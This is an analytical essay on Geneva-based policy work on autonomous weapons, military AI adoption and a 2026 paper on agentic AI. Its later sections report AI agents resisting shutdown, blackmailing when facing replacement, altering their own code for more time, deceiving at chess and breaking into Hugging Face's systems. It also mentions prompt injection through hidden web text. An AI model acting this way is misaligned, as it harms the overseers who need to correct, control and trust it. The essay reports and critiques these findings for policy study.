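France, Russia and the United Kingdom all promised to keep humans in control, but they meant different things by it. Britain counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which hardly any weapon could do. Britain could therefore build a weapon that Russia considered autonomous but Britain did not. Russia might then automate its own weapons to keep up.

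Nadibaidze suggested that OSCE members begin by exchanging information, as they already did on cyber security. They could then agree on a declaration or a manual of good practice with a shared definition of human control. This would apply to all conventional weapons, so members would not have to define autonomous weapons. She thought a ban would be hard to achieve because AI has many civilian uses and, unlike a blinding laser, is not a particular weapon.

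The OSCE also decides by consensus, and relations between Washington and Moscow were already poor. Nadibaidze answered that the OSCE's predecessor had helped the two sides to compromise during the Cold War, and that such a forum was most needed in a time of distrust. Russia invaded Ukraine the month after GCSP published her essay, and the proposal lost whatever chance it had. It would have left out China and Israel in any case. Focusing on human control would also have done less to avoid the dispute over definitions than it seemed, because states disagree just as much about what human control means. But she was right that Russia might accept general language on the subject, as it did in the CCW talks in September 2026.

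### The Geneva Process on AI Principles

By 2022 the Pentagon, NATO and the CCW's members had all adopted principles for military AI or autonomous weapons. Typical principles were that systems should be reliable and traceable and that people should remain responsible for them. GCSP's *The Geneva Process on AI Principles* described these principles as few, vague and inconsistent. The centre set up a research project, the Geneva Process, to find out what the principles meant, how armed forces could apply them and how they related to the law.

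The participants looked at the principles from legal, technical, ethical and military angles. On traceability, for example, an engineer will ask which images and calculations a drone should record. A lawyer will ask whether the record could show that the commander took the required precautions, and an officer will ask whether transmitting the record would reveal the drone's position.

The process had no fixed membership. In June 2022, 19 experts from Europe, Oceania and the Americas discussed the law with representatives of NATO, the EU, the Red Cross and several states. In November, 25 experts, including some from industry, worked through technical cases. GCSP and the Swiss mission then presented the findings at a breakfast at NATO. The main written output was a series of nine articles on the West Point blog, ending with Vestner's on rules of engagement.

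This work is useful to armies that have already adopted such principles. It did not produce a text that governments had agreed on, and it involved a narrow group of participants, even though the centre could bring Chinese and Russian experts together to discuss nuclear weapons. Rivals had little reason to regard the results as neutral.

### What GCSP told the UN

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) counts 73 states that replied. GCSP's *Submission on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) had four contributors, including Jean-Marc Rickli and Simon Cleobury, a former British diplomat who heads the centre's arms control work. GCSP filed it in its own name, without the usual disclaimer,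 which was bold because two members of its Foundation Council, the United States and Russia, oppose binding rules.

GCSP did not wait for an agreed definition of LAWS. It argued that increasingly autonomous weapons were already in use and raised the same legal and ethical concerns whether or not they met one. This is a good reason to keep talking, but a treaty cannot ban weapons without describing them. GCSP also exaggerated how new the technology was, writing that highly autonomous weapons were still fairly distant in 2014, although Israel's Harpy dates from the 1990s. Cheap drones that can recognise vehicles and people are a newer development.

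The submission warns that more states and armed groups can now build such weapons, and that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza are speeding up their development. Its main concern is "nominal" human control, in which a person approves each attack without really judging it. If software proposes 30 targets an hour, one officer has two minutes to judge each, which falls to 12 seconds at 300 targets an hour. Stress and time pressure make people even more likely to accept the software's proposals.

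GCSP (2024) had proposed a stricter standard two months earlier, in its first statement to the CCW experts. It said the person in control must understand the situation and have the mental and physical capacity to question what the machine suggests or does. Twelve seconds would rarely be enough. In the same statement, GCSP claimed clear evidence that targeting with AI does not lead to fewer civilian casualties, but the evidence is weaker than that. Many civilian deaths in a war with AI targeting show that AI does not guarantee restraint, but they do not show how many people would have died if the same army had chosen its targets without AI.

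GCSP supports a two-tier approach, under which states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in accordance with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. A drone that attacks any moving vehicle in a city for a week would be banned, while a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea would be legal within limits. Using a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal, but the ban would add to existing law if it named the features that make a weapon unlawful and stopped states from developing such weapons.

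GCSP wanted the CCW experts to recommend a binding instrument, and thought a ban could be achieved sooner than the second tier. If the experts did not recommend one, it expected most states to support negotiations in the General Assembly, which can decide by majority. It advised against starting there immediately, because a parallel process was unlikely to produce a ban that all the major states would ratify. It suggested that, in the meantime, the Assembly's disarmament committee could hold a yearly session on military AI, and states that had signed political declarations could meet regularly to turn them into codes of conduct.

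### Switzerland's own position

In 2017 Switzerland had proposed a "compliance-based approach" that relied on existing law. A foraus blog post objected that this law dates from a time when AI was science fiction and does not cover a robot that goes rogue and commits war crimes. By 2024 the Swiss government wanted new rules as well.

Switzerland (2024) dated its submission 24 May, the same day as GCSP's. Switzerland and GCSP both supported the two-tier approach and preferred the CCW to other forums. The CCW's attraction is that the major military powers belong to it. India, Japan and South Africa also prefer it, so the fact that it meets in Geneva does not fully explain the preference.

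Switzerland was more specific than GCSP about what to ban. Its list covers weapons too unreliable or unpredictable to follow their commander's intent, weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires, and any others that cannot be used lawfully. It also acknowledged that autonomy might sometimes protect civilians better, which GCSP did not mention. But GCSP asked for a binding ban, while Switzerland only took note of the call for a binding treaty by 2026 and supported negotiations on an "international instrument".

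Switzerland and the GCSP also differ on human control. Switzerland holds that people can exercise it throughout a weapon's life, which would include an engineer programming a missile to attack only radars. The GCSP concentrates on the person who faces the machine's suggestions or actions in combat. The Swiss view is more realistic for fast defensive weapons, but it also makes it easier for an army to claim that a weapon's design already provides enough human control.

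States in the CCW continued to disagree about how to define autonomous weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues, China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most states feared that it would exclude weapons that injure people or destroy property. States also argued over whether an autonomous weapon must "identify" targets as well as select and attack them. If an operator marked ten vehicles as hostile and a drone chose which of them to destroy, a definition that requires all three functions might not cover the drone, because a person did the identifying. Switzerland opposed including "identify" in 2025, although its 2024 description had included identification. The draft definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) kept all three functions.

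### Can anyone check?

Verification is the weakest point in these proposals, because software is as hard to inspect in drones as in nuclear command systems. Two drones may look identical even if only one needs an operator's approval before each attack.

Even after an attack, it can be hard to tell whether a weapon acted without human intervention. In 2021 UN investigators reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Nadibaidze thought it difficult to establish whether anyone had used them that way. In May 2024 GCSP considered it unlikely that any highly autonomous, AI-enabled weapon had attacked without human intervention, but three months later Vestner still cited the Libyan case as an allegation.

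GCSP told the CCW experts in March 2024 that they should consider how to verify human control, but it did not propose a method, and its May submission does not address verification. Nadibaidze proposed exchanging information, which could clear up misunderstandings but would not expose a government that lied. Armies could also keep sealed records of each attack. If they agreed to open them to investigators after an incident, the records would at least help to establish responsibility.

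A rule can still work without inspections. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no verification system, and no army has used such weapons on a large scale. But drones that keep attacking when the enemy jams their radio link are much harder to give up than blinding lasers, which armies can easily do without.

### The summits on military AI

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. REAIM summits cover all military uses of AI, from logistics to targeting, and include companies and researchers. Their results are not binding. GCSP took part in The Hague and again in Seoul in September 2024, where more than 60 countries endorsed a 20-point *Blueprint for Action*.

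China did not endorse it. Vestner and Cleobury explain in Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* that China objected mainly to a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi Jinping affirmed human control over those decisions in a meeting with Joe Biden, so China may have objected more to the wording or the setting than to the principle.

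The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its first plenary session covered AI agents, human control and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks (REAIM, 2026). The agenda was more ambitious than before, but support had fallen. Lagona's *A Race Without Rules* counts 85 delegations but barely 30 endorsements of the final document, *Pathways to Action*, with none from the United States or China. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) adds that the document left out three of the five core recommendations of the commission set up by the first summit. It was unclear whether there would be a fourth summit.

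In an article published just before the meeting, Vestner and Cleobury had warned that the United States would no longer lead the process and that Russia would be absent. The Trump administration had let an earlier American declaration on military AI lapse. The only limit in its new military AI strategy, dated 9 January, was "any lawful use". Vestner and Cleobury conceded that without a major military power behind the summits, a worldwide norm would be even harder to establish.

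Vestner and Cleobury still saw a purpose in the summits. Officers and officials can talk there with the companies that build the systems, which is difficult in formal UN sessions, and armies can learn from each other how to apply principles. They suggested a permanent dialogue between summits. This is a fair defence of the summits as professional training. A Dutch officer may well learn better rules for testing a targeting system, but the Dutch government will learn nothing new about Russia's systems.

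The UN has also taken up military AI as a whole. Bruun and colleagues report that in December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva in June 2026. The United States and Russia voted against.

### The decision of November 2026

The CCW experts had until the end of 2026 to agree on "elements of an instrument" without prejudging its legal nature. In September 2025, 42 member states, including Switzerland, said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number passed 70 during a week of talks in March 2026.

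On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a report by consensus. Diplomats explained it a few days later at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, confirms that humanitarian law applies, and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with that law. It also contains measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The American delegate noted that the group had long been unable to agree on a description. GCSP and Nadibaidze had both looked for ways to avoid describing these weapons, but the CCW had now found a description that the United States, Russia and China could all accept.

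Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the report at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama said the report lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, which GCSP had asked for in 2024 to prevent nominal control. A government could approve the report and still rely on an officer who has 12 seconds per target. Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods of control and saw no need for new prohibitions.

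Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central, but called the report a viable basis for negotiations. It now stated clearly that it wanted a legally binding instrument within the CCW, possibly combined with political commitments, and it rejected a simple extension of the old talks.

The member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next, with the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni presiding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to develop rules within two years, but the agreement leaves open whether they will be legally binding.

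Thöni told reporters that the text uses "elaborate" because some countries had refused to "negotiate" an instrument (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The word does not rule out a treaty. The General Assembly used it in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the binding UN convention on cybercrime. Thöni expected the new work to settle which weapons the law forbids and which it allows within limits, as in the two-tier approach. Campaigners called the result watered down and warned that the technology would move faster than the diplomats.

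The decision gives GCSP and Switzerland part of what they wanted. The work stays in the CCW, the great powers remain involved and there is a deadline. But *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu and Harjani, 2026) traces the divisions among the experts to geopolitical tensions and the defence industry, and neither is likely to change much by 2028. Any one of the 128 members can also stop the process.

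Vestner and Cleobury had predicted in February that anything less than a full negotiating mandate would bring loud calls to move to the General Assembly. Some observers called for this as soon as the November talks ended. A majority there could adopt a stronger text, but it could not make Russia or the United States sign. States adopted treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without the great powers, and both treaties saved many lives. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. They would have the same reason to stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

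## 2019 to 2026: how armed forces should take up AI

Most of the AI that an army can use does work such as sorting reports, planning deliveries or training recruits, rather than selecting targets. The CSS researcher Niklas Masuhr wrote about these uses in *KI als militärische Befähigungstechnologie* (AI as a military enabling technology), No. 251 of *CSS Analyses in Security Policy*, in October 2019, when public debate was mostly about autonomous weapons. He argued that the balance between benefits and risks depends on how an army fits AI into its organisation, equipment and daily work. In 2023 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly complained in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* that governments at the UN had discussed military AI mainly in the talks on autonomous weapons.

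### AI behind the front

Masuhr looked at strategic decisions, training and operations, and summarised his findings in stratos (2023), the Swiss army's journal of military science. In a crisis, software could give a government a faster and more precise picture of the situation and correct for emotion and prejudice. But faster decisions also make a crisis less stable, and algorithms can be biased too. Masuhr also saw a possible problem for the balance of power within a state. If only the general staff can run the software, for example, a parliament will find it hard to dispute the results.

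In training, AI could adapt lessons to each soldier and make exercises more realistic. Masuhr cited media reports that learning software had cut a US Army course on recovering wounded soldiers from twelve hours to six, but he warned that field practice could not necessarily be shortened as much. He also thought armies might overrate results produced with AI, and that technical specialists could become a separate caste.

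The operational uses mainly involve data and supplies. Predictive logistics means forecasting what troops will need before they ask for it. It saves staff work, but an army that trusts its forecasts may keep too little in reserve. Suppose a brigade uses 100 gearboxes a month and stores 300. With good forecasts, it might store only 120. If war triples the demand, that stock will last 12 days instead of a month. Masuhr listed a lack of reserves among the risks, along with dependence on systems that nobody can replace during a war and doubts about whether driverless supply vehicles could handle complex situations.

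### The test in Ukraine

By 2023 Masuhr could compare these expectations with the large-scale war in Ukraine. He found that Ukraine's central strength was combining data. Its Delta system puts information from military and civilian sensors on one digital map that troops at the front can use, and an app called GIS Arta directs artillery fire. Ukrainians had developed many such programs after Russia's first advances into the Donbas in 2014 and 2015. Ukraine also used algorithms to help calculate the ammunition and supplies needed for its successful counter-offensives at Kherson and Kupiansk in autumn 2022.

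Better information did not always lead to better decisions. Before the invasion, anyone could see the Russian build-up on commercial satellite images, but several western European governments thought an attack unlikely, and Ukraine's own government long doubted the American and British warnings. Masuhr concluded that machine learning was unlikely to remove the political reasons for disbelieving a report.

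Masuhr's best evidence for the importance of organisation is how officers used their new equipment. In the first months of the war, many reports described Western-trained junior commanders using it to act on their own initiative. During the defence of Bakhmut in the following winter and spring, officers trained in the Soviet tradition used modern communications to control their subordinates more tightly. The comparison is imperfect because the fighting had also changed from rapid movement to trench warfare, which offers fewer chances for initiative. But it fits his view that an army has to match its technology to its style of command.

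He was cautious about how much anyone could learn from the war so soon. A video of a successful strike doesn't show how much ammunition the attacker used or what it lost. Ukraine restricted news about its own forces, and technology companies had a commercial interest in making their products look effective. Ukraine also relied on American intelligence and Western software, so a country without them might not get the same results.

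### What went wrong in San Francisco

Armies rarely publish their failures, so researchers have little data on how military AI goes wrong. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) instead uses evidence from self-driving cars on public roads. Mary Cummings is an engineering professor at George Mason University and was one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots. The Office of Naval Research paid for part of the work, and GCSP published the paper in February.

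American regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while a car's automation is on. Cummings and a colleague had sorted the reports from San Francisco into four types. The last column of the table illustrates how a similar failure might look in a weapon.

| Type of failure | Share of crashes, 2023 | On the road | In a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver behind hits it | A drone attacks a tractor that it takes for a tank |
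| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | The car reacts badly when a truck backs towards it | A civilian runs to a vehicle that a drone is about to hit |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car drives into a pole or a gate | A drone overlooks people beside its target |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car recognises a cyclist but chooses an unsafe path | A drone identifies its target but attacks from a direction that endangers a school |

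False detections are also a problem in cars that only assist their drivers. Nobody knows exactly what causes them, though shadows and low sun are suspected causes, and Cummings writes that no known method prevents them.

Cummings's main example of a car misinterpreting events is an accident in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cummings, the Cruise car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds ahead, but it sped up and did not sound its horn. It braked hard once it detected the woman, hit her, and then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it moved to the kerb. The car had no sensors underneath and kept no record of having just detected her, whereas a human driver would almost certainly have stopped and looked.

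The designers had foreseen only missed detections and planning mistakes, which together caused 17% of the crashes. The other two types emerged only on real streets. This is the most valuable finding for armies because it suggests that an engineer's list of possible failures can omit the most common ones. Cummings also notes that airlines solved problems with automation in the 1990s by sharing accident reports, while competing car companies do not share theirs.

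### How far the comparison holds

The figures are shares of crashes, so they do not show how often self-driving cars crash. In 50% of self-driving car crashes, another vehicle hits the car from behind, which Cummings compares with about 30% for human drivers. But if human drivers had 100 crashes over a certain distance and self-driving cars had 40, those shares would mean 30 such crashes for human drivers and 20 for self-driving cars. The reports also can't prove that a car braked for nothing, which is why Cummings calls these false detections "possible".

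Other data suggest that some of these cars are fairly safe. In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than with human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result. Cummings rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because remote staff help all these cars when they get confused. That help does not invalidate the lower injury figures, but it matters a great deal for weapons, because an enemy can cut a drone off from remote help by jamming its radio link, whereas a car in difficulty can stop and wait for advice.

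War is harder for AI than driving in other ways too. Other road users mostly want to avoid a collision, whereas an enemy will build decoys and hide tanks among civilian lorries. Cars drive the same streets for years and collect data every day, while an army may have to fight in a place its software has never seen. The percentages will not carry over to weapons, because weapons do different jobs and their mistakes have different consequences. A car brakes after a false detection, which is usually harmless, but a weapon may kill someone.

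How useful the road data is to an army depends on what the army wants to automate. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues that "AI" covers too much, so people should judge particular types of system and their uses, in armies and elsewhere. Monocle names four kinds that armed forces use: guidance for drones that lose contact, recognition of vehicles, navigation without GPS, and software that plans routes and coordinates units. Self-driving cars offer useful evidence on recognition and navigation, and are directly relevant to the driverless supply vehicles that Masuhr was unsure about in 2019. They offer little evidence about a program that forecasts ammunition needs, and Cummings herself writes that most AI in today's weapons follows fixed rules and does not learn from data.

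### Language models in weapons

Cummings considers generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, even less suitable for weapons. She ranks applications by how much harm a failure could do and by how "non-deterministic" they are, meaning how much their outputs can vary for the same input. Weapons controlled by generative AI rank worst on both measures.

The second measure is a poor guide to reliability. An image-recognition program with fixed settings may give the same answer to the same photograph 1,000 times and still mistake a bus for a tank when the shadows get longer. By contrast, a robot vacuum cleaner, one of Cummings's own examples, changes direction with no apparent logic but covers the whole floor. Repeating the same input doesn't show how often a system fails under the conditions of the mission, which is what a commander needs to know.

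Some of her evidence was also old by February 2026. She cites studies from 2024 to support her claim that generative AI cannot reliably solve mathematical problems. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. She also reports that GPT-4 achieves at best 53% accuracy in spatial reasoning, but the study she cites for that figure was about programs that generate images from text. Still, these advances do not make a language model safe to put in a missile, because a model that can prove a difficult theorem can still invent facts, and there may be no time to notice the error before the weapon acts on it.

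Cummings is dismissive of arguments about existential risk from AI in weapons. She says they presume that AI works as intended and can reach general or even superhuman intelligence, when current systems cannot reliably recognise a pedestrian. Her point about intelligence is a fair challenge to some of these arguments, but she is mistaken that they presume AI works as intended. People who fear loss of control mostly worry about systems that do not, and an AI system that is dangerously bad at one task can still be dangerously good at another. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had a goal that nobody had meant to give them and the skill to pursue it.

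### Testing instead of a ban

Cummings opposes a general ban on AI in weapons because the same technology runs smart-home devices and plans airliners' routes. This is a weak objection to a ban on particular uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chlorine as a weapon even though waterworks use it. Cummings does not seem to oppose every ban, since her notes list her 2025 conference paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*.

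She proposes "meaningful human certification". Weapons often move too fast for anyone to supervise them, so people should exercise their judgement beforehand by testing the system and deciding whether to approve it. The standard that GCSP proposed in 2024 relied instead on a person who can question the machine during the attack. Certification is more realistic for a missile that arrives in seconds. But because it happens before the attack, an officer cannot use it to find out whether a family has just entered the target building, so it would have to come with limits on where and when an army may use the weapon.

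Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges, because simulations contain only what their designers thought of. The United States has cut its staff for testing AI, so she suggests that the UN, NATO and interested countries develop detailed test protocols together and share the cost of the ranges with companies. Allies might well do this, but rivals are less likely to, since an enemy who learned from a test report that a drone mistakes wet roads for rivers would know how to stop it.

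### Slow ministries and fast suppliers

In October 2026 CSS published an account of a web talk on almost the opposite worry, that armed forces take up AI too slowly. *Caught Between* (Raska 2026) describes defence ministries as attached to old weapons, established procedures and their own interests, and as deeply averse to risk. Drones and AI can change within months, whereas doctrine, procurement and force structure take years to change. Technology companies are faster, but they bring commercial priorities and new dependencies. For Michael Raska, who co-edited the book on AI in defence to which Rickli contributed, the central question is who directs military innovation, and for what purpose.

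Raska argues that armed forces first need to rethink how wars work. In his view, Western forces favour large platforms such as ships and aircraft, strict hierarchies and physical destruction. If they "bolt AI" onto this model, they may only do the same things faster without asking whether those things still make sense. For example, an air force could use AI to plan its raids in one hour instead of ten and still lose most of its aircraft on the ground to cheap drones. He adds that states increasingly gain strategic advantages through information, economic pressure and control of networks and supply chains.

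Others have reached similar conclusions. *The Unfinished Military Revolution*, from CSDS, a research centre in Brussels, finds that Europe's rearmament favours traditional platforms over structural change. It says the United States and China, by contrast, buy weapons to fit their own ideas of how to fight. But the United States also finds it difficult to adopt AI, even with the richest military in the world and a White House that wants to do so "aggressively". Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks that the Pentagon has to overcome.

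An expert discussion can cover matters that nobody measures, such as why a general prefers a new ship to 10,000 drones, but it can't show how much the delays weaken armed forces or which reform would shorten them. Experts also misjudge how armies will adapt. In the 2023 issue of stratos, Tobias Vestner and Arthur Lusenti of GCSP concluded that Russia was practically out of the high-level competition in military robotics for the near future, though it could compete in cheap tactical drones. By 2025 Russia was sending hundreds of long-range attack drones against Ukraine in a single night. Cheap drones have not made expensive weapons obsolete either. Ukraine still needs Patriot missiles, which cost several million dollars each, to stop ballistic missiles.

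### Speed or reliability

Thomas Süssli, then head of the Swiss army, argued for speed in his editorial for the same issue. He wrote that the fastest player would win in future, not the biggest, and that people must be allowed to make mistakes and learn from them. This is good advice for an office introducing new planning software, but a mistake by a weapon that selects targets could kill civilians.

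An army can't update a whole weapon system every month and also meet Cummings's standard of proof. To be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, which takes 60 days at 50 trials a day. If the supplier changes the software every month, the tests are out of date before they finish. An army can save time by fully retesting only the parts that affect targeting, or by approving the weapon for fewer situations, such as attacks on ships far from any coast.

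Waiting is also more dangerous for an army at war than for one at peace. Ukraine might sensibly use a drone that misses half the time, because the alternative could be losing a town. An army at peace has time to test, but it lacks the battlefield data it needs to decide what to test for. Masuhr's survey is useful to such an army because most of the uses it covers do not involve weapons. If a supply forecast is wrong one time in 20 and an officer checks it, the army can tolerate the errors and improve the program while using it.

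Cummings and Raska agree that suppliers should not settle these questions. Raska wants defence organisations to keep the authority to define military requirements and acceptable risks, while Cummings wants governments and international organisations to set the tests. A supplier has already made such a decision in Ukraine, where the army relied on SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet. In February 2023 SpaceX disclosed that it had curbed the use of Starlink for controlling drones. GLOBSEC's *Public Private Relationships in European Defence Tech* (2026) describes a wider European reliance on American providers.

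Public control does not guarantee caution. Monocle reports that in early March 2026 the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to relax safeguards against fully autonomous lethal uses. Here the supplier wanted the stricter limit, which was also much closer to Cummings's view of generative AI in weapons. A government has a better claim than a company to decide what its army may do, because voters can remove it. But it will decide badly if it cannot judge the product. A ministry that wants to set its own standard needs engineers who can test each update, a contract that gives them access to the software, and a way to keep operating if the supplier withdraws.

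## April 2026: AI agents as a threat to international stability

Targeting software is hard to test even when it does only one job. An AI agent is harder to test because it chooses its own next step, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), published in April 2026 as No. 37 of the GCSP's Geneva Papers, addresses this problem. It examines what agents could do for armies, criminals and terrorists, and how this might destabilise relations between states. Jean-Marc Rickli had been writing about AI and strategic stability since 2018. Tobias Knappe is a project and research officer at the centre.

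The paper is a literature review with 368 endnotes, no experiments and no stated method. Four outside readers commented on earlier versions: Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who used to direct the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center; John Mallery, who works in computer science at MIT; Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab; and Martin Dion, a senior vice president at the bank BCV. The paper also uses Dion's conversations with the authors as a source.

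The paper reviews a young field, and its sources are uneven. They include laboratory studies, but also Forbes columns, LinkedIn posts and material from companies that sell agents. Rickli and Knappe write that the first army to adopt agents effectively could gain a significant advantage. Their sources for this are Scale AI, which has a Pentagon contract to build agents, and an article co-written by the former general David Petraeus. They acknowledge the hype around agents and warn of "agent washing", in which companies sell ordinary chatbots as agents. They cite a 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of self-proclaimed vendors offered real agents.

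### What makes a system an agent

Rickli and Knappe distinguish autonomy, the power to act and decide independently, from agency, the degree to which a system can adapt and reach complex goals in complex environments with little supervision. The Harpy drone, for example, is autonomous because it attacks radars without human approval, but it doesn't have much agency because it has only one goal and one way of reaching it.

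An AI agent has four parts. In an agent that keeps a brigade supplied with fuel, the perception module reads stock lists, weather reports and drivers' messages. The cognitive module, built around a large language model, divides the goal into smaller tasks and picks a plan. The action module orders fuel and redirects lorries through other software. The learning module uses the results to do better next time. This last part is idealised, because most of today's agents do not retrain themselves while they work. Instead, they keep notes, and the developer trains the next model.

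Agents can also work in teams. One might write a program while another tests it and a third corrects the errors. Such teams can catch mistakes that a single agent would miss, but they can also pass a mistake from one agent to the next.

Rickli and Knappe count all of this as "human-agency" AI, meaning that people set the broad goals and the machine only works out how to reach them. This assumption suits security experts because it means a person or a state is always behind the machine's actions. But Rickli and Knappe also report experiments in which agents pursued goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown, which weakens the assumption.

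### Military uses by role and date

Rickli and Knappe sort the military uses of AI agents by three roles. As an analytical enabler, an agent helps people understand a situation and plan. As a force multiplier, it lets the same force achieve more. As a disruptor, it changes the rules of military competition. They then estimate when each use might arrive.

| When | Analytical enabler | Force multiplier | Disruptor |
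|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated since 2024 | Some abilities in controlled experiments | Partly autonomous cyber attacks | Malware that adapts its tactics a little, as a proof of concept |
| Plausible in one to three years | Better awareness of the battlefield, decision support, automated planning, war-gaming, proposals for action | Autonomous writing of military software, fully autonomous cyber attacks | Autonomous influence operations |
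| Speculative, more than three years away | None listed | Weapons that carry out whole missions as agents, defensive agents that deter physical attacks, closer teamwork with soldiers in combat | Fully adaptive malware, swarms without central control, biological risks from agents |

The dates are judgements, and Rickli and Knappe give no formula for them. Some of the uses in the middle row had arguably begun by April 2026. Rickli and Knappe cite press reports that the US military used a Palantir system containing Anthropic's model Claude to propose hundreds of targets in the war against Iran. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One officer checking all of them would have had 86 seconds for each, while 20 officers dividing them up would have had nearly half an hour for each. The number of people checking therefore matters as much as the speed of the software. GCSP's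 2024 warning about "nominal" human control applies here, even though the system reportedly proposed targets and did not pursue them as an agent would.

The evidence for the bottom row is thin, as the paper acknowledges. In January 2026 the Chinese army confirmed tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones, but the paper defines a swarm as having no central control. It reports finding no documented case of a swarm choosing its own tactics in combat. Such a swarm would need communications that survive jamming and a way to avoid hitting its own side.

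The table lists only things that somebody might want an agent to do. Although the paper discusses at length agents that do things nobody wanted, the table omits them, and this omission became important within months.

### Old risks made worse, and new ones

Rickli and Knappe divide the risks into amplified risks, which other AI systems already pose, and agent-specific ones. The amplified risks include invented facts, biased data, reasoning that nobody can inspect, leaks of sensitive information, and objectives that do not match what people want.

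Errors compound because agents work in many steps. A chatbot that gets one answer in 100 wrong is still fairly useful, but an agent that makes an undetected error in one step out of 100 has only a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task without a mistake. If it passes its results to other agents, they will build on the error.

One risk specific to agents is that hidden text on a website may trick them into following a stranger's instructions instead of their owner's. There is also no common standard for verifying who sent a request. A supply depot, for example, must be able to tell whether a request comes from a captain, the captain's agent or an impostor imitating the agent. Groups of agents can also behave in ways that none of them showed when tested alone. Rickli and Knappe compare this with the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and about $1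 trillion in value briefly disappeared.

An AI agent that may only read files can do little damage, but it cannot repair anything. Letting it change files, send messages and spend money makes it more useful, but also lets a successful attacker do more damage.

Rickli and Knappe also list experiments in which AI systems deceived people or resisted oversight. In tests by Anthropic, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. A system built for scientific research tried to change its own code to get more time, and several models playing chess used deception when they were losing. Most of these situations were staged, so they show what a system can do but give little indication of how often it would do it in ordinary use. Rickli and Knappe also cite a story that circulated in 2023, in which a military drone killed its operator in a simulation because he had told it to abort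 a strike. They acknowledge that this was a US Air Force thought experiment, which means it is not evidence of how AI systems behave, yet they still use it to suggest that such cases may become more probable.

The paper's two kinds of risk overlap. It places misaligned objectives in one and deception in the other, but an agent that deceives its supervisor usually has both problems. The division still helps a defence ministry decide what to do, because waiting for a better model may reduce invented facts, but the ministry would still have to decide which agents may enter its network.

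### How agents could destabilise relations between states

The political argument begins, like Fischer and Wenger's in 2019, with a race that tempts states and companies to use AI before it is safe. Rickli and Knappe doubt that rushing gives an army an advantage. An army that gives insecure agents access to its networks may also be giving its enemy access, and "fast followers" who learn from its mistakes could do better. The warning is sensible, but an army that expects war soon will find it hard to follow.

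Attack could then outpace defence. Most cyber defences rely on people, who need hours or days to understand an intrusion that an agent carries out in minutes. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese actors had used agents in an espionage campaign against 30 organisations. In April 2026 it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws in every major operating system and web browser during internal tests. But the same ability helps defenders, and Anthropic gave the model to selected partners so that they could repair their software first. Rickli and Knappe conclude that either attackers or defenders could gain the advantage.

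Agents also speed up decisions. Rickli and Knappe note that military decision cycles often last between 24 and 72 hours. If one side's agents cut this to two hours, the other side must either match that speed or accept that its orders will arrive too late. In 2019, Rickli made much the same argument about nuclear warning. With agents, the argument also applies to ordinary operations, where governments have far fewer rules about which decisions a person must make.

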